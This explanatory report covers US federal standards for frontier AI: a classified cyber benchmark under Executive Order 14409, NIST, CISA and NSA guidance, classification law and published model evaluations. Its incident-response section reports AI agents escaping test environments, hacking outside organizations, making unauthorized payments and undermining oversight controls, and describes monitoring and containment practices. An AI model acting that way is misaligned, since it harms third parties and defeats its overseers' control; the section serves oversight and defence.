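# NIST, CISA and classified standards for frontier AI in the United States

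## Who sets federal security standards, and what classification means

Several United States government agencies write standards and advice for computer security, and some now also assess the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of this work is public. An exception is the test of hacking abilities that determines whether the government wants to examine a frontier model before its release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. A company preparing to release one can see neither the test nor the threshold for government interest.

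The test comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, agencies maintain a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach its classified threshold and so become "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose whether to give the government access to these models before release. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that only giving access is voluntary, since no company can opt out of the label.

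### The line between civilian and national security systems

Federal law divides the government's computer systems into national security systems and all others. The definition, in title 44 of the United States Code as published on the government's govinfo site, covers systems used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence work, national security cryptology, the command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Payroll and logistics software does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it.

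The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Department of Commerce, develops security standards and guidelines for ordinary federal systems but cannot impose them itself. The Secretary of Commerce has that power under a provision titled *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards* in the legal database Counsel Stack. The same provision leaves standards for national security systems to other laws and to the President.

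The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees security practices at civilian federal agencies. Its strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which the statute on govinfo defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB policy. CISA's authority to issue directives does not cover national security systems or private companies. It can only offer companies advice and services.

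NSA and the Committee on National Security Systems set security standards for national security systems. NSA is the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, within the Department of Defense, which now also goes by Department of War. Trump re-established the Committee, a small interagency body, on June 12, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. A National Security Council staff member chairs the Committee. Its members are the chief information officers of the Department of War, the intelligence community and the federal government as a whole, acting for their superiors, and NSA's deputy national manager, acting for NSA's director. The Committee's directives bind every agency that owns or operates a national security system. As National Manager for these systems, NSA's director sets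 minimum cryptographic requirements and can issue emergency directives. Neither NIST nor CISA has a seat on the Committee, but the Secretary of Commerce and CISA's director may recommend advisers.

Under the June memorandum, national security systems must meet or exceed NIST's public standards unless the Committee decides otherwise. The statute also makes the budget office responsible for keeping NIST's standards and those for national security systems complementary "to the maximum extent feasible".

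A commercial AI model running on its developer's own servers falls outside this scheme, because it is not a federal system of either kind until an agency starts using it or hires the developer to run it. NSA's role in judging commercial models before release therefore comes from Executive Order 14409, not from its role as National Manager. The order gave NIST only a consulting role in designing the test. NIST's center for AI testing leads the unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, under voluntary agreements with developers.

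On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in their non-statutory documents. MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the new term legally covers the same technologies, so it implies no particular level of capability. That fall, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Older documents keep the former wording, and Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still mix the two.

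### From advice to law

Whether anyone has to follow a NIST document depends on how Congress, a regulator or a government buyer has used it. The same technical content can carry several levels of obligation at once.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | NIST, CISA and others | Nobody, unless a law, contract or regulator adopts it |
| Contract term | The agency that is buying | The company that signs the contract |
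| Mandatory federal standard | The Secretary of Commerce, using NIST's work | Federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them |
| Binding operational directive | CISA | Civilian federal agencies |
| Committee directive | The Committee on National Security Systems | Agencies that own or operate national security systems |
| Regulation | An agency to which Congress has given the power | Everyone within its scope, private companies included |

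These rules usually reach private companies through contracts. Agency heads must apply the relevant standards and directives to contractor-run systems as well as their own, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, and they do so by writing obligations into the contract. The June memorandum works the same way. It is addressed to agencies, but it also applies to contractors that operate national security systems for them, according to the National Law Review (2026). An AI developer that hosts a model on a classified government network can expect the Committee's requirements to arrive as contract terms.

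NIST's guidance can become mandatory without any change to its text. NIST Special Publication 800-171, for example, describes how organizations outside the government should protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government material that is not classified. Rules of this kind have traditionally applied to defense contractors. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed extending them to contractors of civilian agencies, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. Under the proposal, contractors that hold CUI would have to comply with the publication's third revision, and only contracts for off-the-shelf goods would be exempt, according to the National Law Review. Requirements can also loosen suddenly. Three weeks after the proposal, Mayer Brown noted, the Department of War suspended the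 rollout of its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

Participation in the review of frontier models is voluntary, which puts the review at the bottom of this scale. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary arrangement may leave gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. The arrangement is also voluntary in a different sense from NIST's guidance. A company can read NIST's advice and follow half of it without ever contacting the government, but it can't find out where its model stands against a secret threshold without dealing with the agencies that set it.

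### What the government may classify

In federal law, "classified" is a status that particular officials confer under particular rules, though in everyday speech the word often just means "secret". President Barack Obama issued the current rules as Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the system, reproduces as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). They are still in force, and ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, described them as the governing rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

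An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority". The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates have it, and some of them may delegate it in writing.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced or controls it.
- The information concerns at least one of eight subjects: military plans, weapons or operations; foreign government information; intelligence activities and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the safeguarding of nuclear materials; vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security; and weapons of mass destruction.
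- The official can reasonably expect unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubts about which level applies, and must not classify the information if they have significant doubts about the need to.

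Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify a classification level or subject category for the benchmark. The categories for technological matters and for the capabilities of systems both seem to fit, and test material drawn from NSA's own operations could fall under intelligence methods. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something more that meets the standard for classification. A set of hacking problems could therefore be classified even if some of the problems were already public.

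The condition about government ownership or control matters most to developers. If a company tests its own model with its own staff and test questions, the government neither owns nor controls the results, and Executive Order 13526 gives officials no basis for classifying them. NSA's results for the same model could be classified even if they were nearly identical to the results the company is free to publish.

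Most classified documents inherit their status from existing classified material or an official classification guide. Anyone who summarizes such material or works from such a guide must carry the existing marking forward, and needs no original classification authority to do so. A report on a single model's performance would probably become classified this way, without anyone judging whether that result could do harm. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force acknowledged in August 2026 that hundreds of officials with original authority were relying on outdated programs, which contributed to high error rates and frequent overclassification. NSA belongs to the same department as the Air Force, but the acknowledgment did not concern the benchmark itself.

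The order bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Nor may anything stay classified indefinitely. An official who cannot name an earlier date must normally mark the information for declassification after 10 years, and may extend this to 25. Even 10 years is a very long time in AI development. A threshold set in 2026 could stay secret until 2036, when it would have little practical use.

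A security clearance alone does not entitle a person to read everything classified at that level. ISOO's text of the order sets three conditions for access: an agency must have found the person eligible, and the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the specific information. An AI company engineer with a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job still has no claim to see the benchmark. The company also needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. These conditions apply even though Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate".

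People who lawfully hold classified information may challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so. A developer that has never received the threshold can't bring such a challenge. Like other outsiders, it can request a declassification review, with a final appeal to an interagency panel, but the wait may be long. ISOO reported more than 1,200 appeals pending before the panel in August 2026, over half of which were there because an agency had missed its deadline to respond.

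### Classified, controlled and unpublished

Much government information that the public cannot see is unclassified. Some of it is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting. Many personal records are CUI, as are some business secrets that companies give to agencies. Recipients don't need a security clearance, but they must handle CUI as instructed. CUI has its own executive order and regulations, and ISOO (2026) revised its guidance on them on September 2. Every contract that requires access to CUI must now include specific directions on marking and safeguarding it, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026).

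Other documents are merely unpublished: an agency has written them but not released them. Officials can usually share such a document with a company, although they may ask for a nondisclosure agreement first. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release it or cite one of the law's exemptions. A single document can contain both classified and unclassified material. Classifiers must mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, move a small classified portion into a separate addendum.

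The arrangements for frontier models fall into more than one of these categories. The benchmark and its threshold are classified, so the agencies could not lawfully tell a company lawyer without a clearance what the threshold is. The review framework, under which developers voluntarily give the government access to covered models, was complete by August 2026 and remains unpublished. Executive Order 14409 required secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so the agencies could show the framework to that lawyer unless they have marked it classified.

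## What NIST publishes on frontier AI and how its center tests models

Anyone can read NIST's guidance on AI, often while it is still in draft. The agency usually begins with a workshop or a request for information. It then posts a draft and takes written comments for a month or two. It revises the text, sometimes through several drafts, before issuing a final version.

NIST took about seven months to produce Special Publication 800-218A, on developing AI models securely. In December 2023 it asked the public for information about several tasks that President Joe Biden had given it in Executive Order 14110. One reply came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended giving outside auditors and testers sufficient access to models and enough independence, expertise and resources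 to examine them. NIST held a workshop on secure development in January 2024, posted a draft on April 29, took comments until early June and published the final text on July 26.

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service recorded, but NIST kept the publication and still listed it among its AI security work in slides for a January 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026). NIST moved more slowly on AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of AI models. It posted a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Trump rescinded the order that had prompted the work.

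### Guidance for frontier developers

NIST's advice is spread over many documents, most of them written for a much wider audience than frontier developers. The table gives the date of each version it describes, and NIST may have revised the drafts since.

| Document | What a frontier developer should do under it | Version described |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) | Assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them in context, measure them and act on the results | Final, January 2023 |
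| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Apply the framework to 12 risks of generative models, including help with weapons, false output and weak security | Final, July 2024 |
| Secure-development profile (SP 800-218A) | Protect model weights and training data, check the data for tampering and record where components came from | Final, July 2024 |
| Misuse-risk guidance (AI 800-1) | Forecast how people could misuse a planned model, set limits on acceptable risk and deploy only with adequate safeguards | Second draft, January 2025 |
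| Control overlays for securing AI systems | Adapt controls from NIST's general security catalog to AI, with one planned overlay for developers | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Secure AI systems, use AI for cyber defense and prepare for attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Benchmark-evaluation guidance (AI 800-2) | Choose benchmarks that fit the question, document the test settings and report uncertainty | Draft, January 2026 |

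The Risk Management Framework is the oldest and most general of these. A hospital buying a scheduling tool can use it as readily as a company training a frontier model. It also became politically contested when the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

AI 800-1 is the closest in subject to the classified benchmark. Its second draft has appendices on chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse and the design of measurement tasks, but it lets each developer set its own limits on acceptable risk. None of the seven documents in the table gives a score at which the government would want to examine a model, so a company could follow all of them and still not know whether NSA would consider its model covered.

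Some NIST publications contain little advice. In March, NIST (2026) published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment that draws on three workshops and a literature review. It mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions, including repeated calls for more guidance. Such a report can still give developers an early sign of what NIST may write about next.

### The October 2026 practices for incidents in training and testing

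NIST's most specific guidance for frontier developers concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*.

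The work began with the AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the government's existing advice on responding to incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that assignment in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on May 14, which had more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The subject became urgent that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organization, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, as Gold recounted for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

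NIST's standard guide to incident response, SP 800-61, did not quite fit the summer's incidents, in which the AI system itself had done the damage. The guide dates from 2004, and its third revision, from 2025, addresses cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, noted that an AI system can be the victim or target of such an incident, which matches the existing working definition, but can also play other roles.

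The three agencies therefore defined a new category of event, the "SI control incident", in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The National Law Review lists examples that include making unauthorized payments and contacting outside parties without permission. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

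This definition excludes some events that might look the same from outside as those it covers. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which older guidance exists. But investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so a company would probably have to start both kinds of response at once.

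The practices fall into five phases:

- Prepare: Give agents only the access their tasks require, build ways to stop them quickly and rehearse the response. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a training run or test begins.
- Detect: Define what each agent may do, watch for departures from it and make sure that agents cannot interfere with the monitoring.
- Respond: Shut down the activity, pause similar agents and preserve enough evidence to reconstruct what happened.
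- Recover: Confirm that containment works before restarting, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident. Recovery during training should not teach the model to hide the same behavior.
- Report: Notify affected organizations, meet any legal reporting duties, share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST's center and NSA, and inform the public where appropriate.

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Organizations that only use such agents may apply them too. CISA singled out unreleased models with reduced safeguards in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

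In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticizes this audience as too narrow and counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The agencies ask developers to notify such victims, including those whose systems an agent used only to reach another target. But they give victims little help in detecting intrusions themselves, and notice can come late. The same author says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

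The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they do not intend to give legal or compliance advice. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect the practices to be used to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

The drafting seems to have been less open than NIST's usual process. ExecutiveGov reported that feedback came from members of Task Group 8, which covers agent monitoring and containment within NIST's AI consortium, and mentioned no public comment period. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans more work on the subject, including an update of SP 800-61. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Companies that want to influence these texts early will probably need to join the consortium or the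 community of interest that NIST plans to set up.

### Testing agreements with developers

CAISI, now CAISSI, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and their partnerships continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

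The agreements allow the center to evaluate models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help evaluators measure dangerous capabilities, because a model that declines to write an attack may be unable to write it or may only be trained to refuse, and evaluators can tell which only by testing a version that attempts the task. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so a developer with an agreement may already have had a model tested in one before Executive Order 14409.

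By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published only a few. The Congressional Research Service observed that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. But the agreements did not rule out publication, and in late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A model without a published evaluation may therefore still have been tested.

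A few days after the center announced the May agreements, it deleted the announcement from its website at the White House's request, Gold reported, citing unnamed sources. The White House reportedly said the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was about to sign. Gold did not report that the agreements themselves had ended.

The center is small for this work. Gold put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US center has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days in April 2026, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026).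 NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director and still held the post in November. The center's duties are not written into law, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave as one reason the administration sidelined it so easily.

### What a published evaluation contains

Most of the center's recent public evaluations concern Chinese models. It can often test these without an agreement because many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. An early example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

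CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method in more detail. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The center downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models over the internet. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, the filters developers place around a model.

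One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, a model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running its own code. The score is the percentage of available markers that the model reaches. The other hacking test in the table draws on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

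| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking, public) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models on the science questions but was far behind on hacking and on PortBench, a software test that the center keeps private. This may be partly because public questions leak into training data. The center made this point about Z.ai's own coding claims, which held up less well on a test the model could not have seen. But science scores above 90% also leave little room for models to differ, and GLM-5.2 trailed on the public hacking tests too.

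The center combines such results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. On its scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-rated model has an even chance, the higher-rated one has about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

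In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request showed bad intent. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step without any stated bad intent. Refusals also offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users who run it themselves can remove them.

A second evaluation, which the center ran with its British counterpart, UK AISI, measured longer attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026, reports how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed when attacking a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten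 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability was also more uncertain than the estimates for other models, because it came from ExploitBench alone.

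These figures are sensitive to the details of a test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 comparison a few weeks later. In the center's mathematics tests, its scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Different collections of tests can also support different conclusions. In spring 2026 the center judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. To compare its own results with the center's, a developer would have to copy the setup closely, which it cannot do for the classified benchmark.

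### Tests with withheld questions

Evaluators have an ordinary scientific reason to keep test questions secret. Once questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability.

In July 2026, NIST launched a program based on this idea, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the program separately from the frontier-model center. Under a road map dated July 24 (NIST, 2026), outside organizations can submit datasets and tasks, while developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment where developers never see the data. It plans to publish a leaderboard listing each model's name, task, metric, score and uncertainty.

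The program will not soon help a company estimate its standing on the classified benchmark. It started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and have enough security to use controlled unclassified information. The timetable depends on how many organizations take part.

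CAISSI also helped develop a test with withheld questions. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67%. Models answered most questions even when they recognized the possibility of harm.

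Developers can learn what AITE and DualChem cover and how models scored on them without seeing the questions. NIST's experience suggests that an evaluator can keep a test valid by withholding the questions, without also hiding its subject or results. The classified benchmark may need more secrecy for other reasons, for example if its tasks reveal weaknesses in real systems.

### The reported halt to publication

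In June 2026 several outlets and politicians began to say that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The claim goes back to an article by Amrith Ramkumar in the Wall Street Journal on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the article when he asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Khanna also cited it in August.

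The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed its report that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order. The center would continue to test models and share results inside the government. Some later versions described a broader restriction. Budd wrote that the center had been directed to "cease" publishing, whereas a pause tied to the order could end once agencies had carried it out.

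No written directive has become public, nor has an explanation from NIST. The center did not immediately respond to Gizmodo. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. In August, Gold's sources offered some support for the account, saying that the White House had told the center to stop communicating with the public and even to stay out of interagency meetings.

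Whatever the instruction was, the center did not stop publishing completely. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but includes a stock market figure from July 17, so the center must have released it at least five weeks after the Journal's article. The center published the Kimi K3 assessment on July 23 and updated it on August 12. In October, it published DualChem and the practices for control incidents. AP's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

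The record better fits a narrower restriction. Both model assessments since June were of Chinese open-weight models, although the GLM-5.2 report also gave hacking scores for leading American models. The center may have been allowed to publish on foreign models while keeping its reviews of American ones private. Alternatively, officials may have relaxed the pause or approved these reports individually.

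The content of the reports has changed too. In 2025 the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on the subject, even though the AI Action Plan directs the center to study it. Khanna gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until September 1 to explain the blocked reports and say whether the center would test for propaganda and censorship in future.

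Two former officials told AP that by November the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political appointees could now alter or suppress the center's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more influence and money.

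## What CISA issues: directives for agencies and advice for everyone else

CISA can give orders, called directives, only to civilian federal agencies, but it encourages everyone else to follow them. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency posts its directives publicly so that other organizations can adopt them as best practice, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology. Following the directives is less voluntary for AI developers when they sell to the government.

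### Orders, warnings and shared information

A binding operational directive usually sets lasting requirements, such as how quickly agencies must fix security flaws. An emergency directive deals with a specific, urgent threat, often a flaw in one company's product. Nick Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, described such orders in FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) as one way to push quick fixes across government and industry. By June 2026 he was CISA's acting director.

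CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It started the catalog in 2021 with a directive that set deadlines for federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Private companies can use the catalog to decide what to fix first, but many fall behind. The security company Tenable cited a Verizon report that found organizations had fully fixed only 26% of catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

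Joint advisories are not binding. CISA writes them with NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, most often the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand).

Companies also send information to CISA, mainly through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. A 2015 law protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats. In October 2025 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged Congress to renew that law for the long term, but added that companies would share more if they saw the government act on what they sent.

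### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA issued its main directive of 2026 on June 10, eight days after Executive Order 14409 gave it 30 days to produce directives and guidance. The directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), changes how civilian agencies decide which security flaws to fix first. CISA cites AI as one reason for the change. Once a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who has not installed it. CISA warns that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react".

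Agencies rank each flaw by four questions:

- Exposure: Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Known exploitation: Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Impact: Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for software vulnerabilities. Only the agency using the software can answer the first, because the answer depends on where the agency has installed it. A flaw that looks severe can therefore rank below a milder one if the milder flaw is on a public website and attackers are already exploiting it.

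Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous combinations, Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. For other flaws, they have 14 days, 60 days or until the next major upgrade, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*. In the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch, since a patch does not remove an intruder.

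CISA (2026) also requires agencies to identify and tag their publicly exposed systems, let CISA scan them, and confirm their lists of internet addresses every quarter. Agencies had until August 7 to update their policies. The deadlines for fixing flaws apply from December 7, 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive.

The ranking works best for flaws that somebody has already reported. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed to gaps in the guidance for flaws that are not yet in the catalog and flaws with no patch. An AI model that finds a previously unknown flaw creates such a case. The directive also does not address how dangerous a model is, because a model's hacking ability has no CVE number and agencies cannot patch it.

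### How a directive reaches an AI developer

The directive covers systems that agencies run and systems that others run on their behalf. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says this includes cloud services and contractor-owned systems that process federal data, but not every device in a contractor's back office. The directive would cover a chatbot that an AI company hosts for a civilian agency, but not normally the computers the company uses to train its models.

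CISA holds the agency, not the company, responsible for meeting the deadlines. But it has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, as the Wiley alert noted. An agency that has to fix a flaw in three days needs a supplier that has agreed to meet that deadline.

Cloud services face a more direct demand from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies them for government use. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the date up to December 7, 2026. Providers that miss it can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke their certification.

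FedRAMP's rules are stricter than the directive in places. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary, but they may block the route to a flaw first and repair it later. An AI developer with a certified service can lose access to federal customers for breaking these rules, a penalty the directive itself does not carry.

Emergency directives reach cloud providers the same way, but faster. After one in October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) told providers to email every agency customer once they had completed the required action, and to file copies in a secure repository. For another, FedRAMP gave providers until 5 p.m. on April 29, 2026, to complete a response form and said it would publicly name those that failed to follow its rules.

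### Advice on AI

CISA writes most of its AI advice jointly with other agencies. NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* lists guidance on data security from May 22, 2025, and guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines) from December 3, 2025. The agencies wrote both mainly for organizations that use AI, but each also affects developers.

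The data security guidance covers three risks: untrustworthy data suppliers, deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. The first two are mainly the job of developers, who should record where training data came from, control who can change it, and use cryptographic checks to detect tampering. Drift mostly concerns operators, who see how a system performs in use.

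For operational technology, the agencies leave the main decisions to the plant's operator, who should decide whether the plant needs AI at all, keep people responsible for safety, and have other controls to fall back on if the AI fails. Developers should answer the operator's questions, such as whether a product contains AI, where its data goes and whether the customer can switch the AI off. The guidance is not binding on operators or developers, but a utility can include those questions in its purchasing terms.

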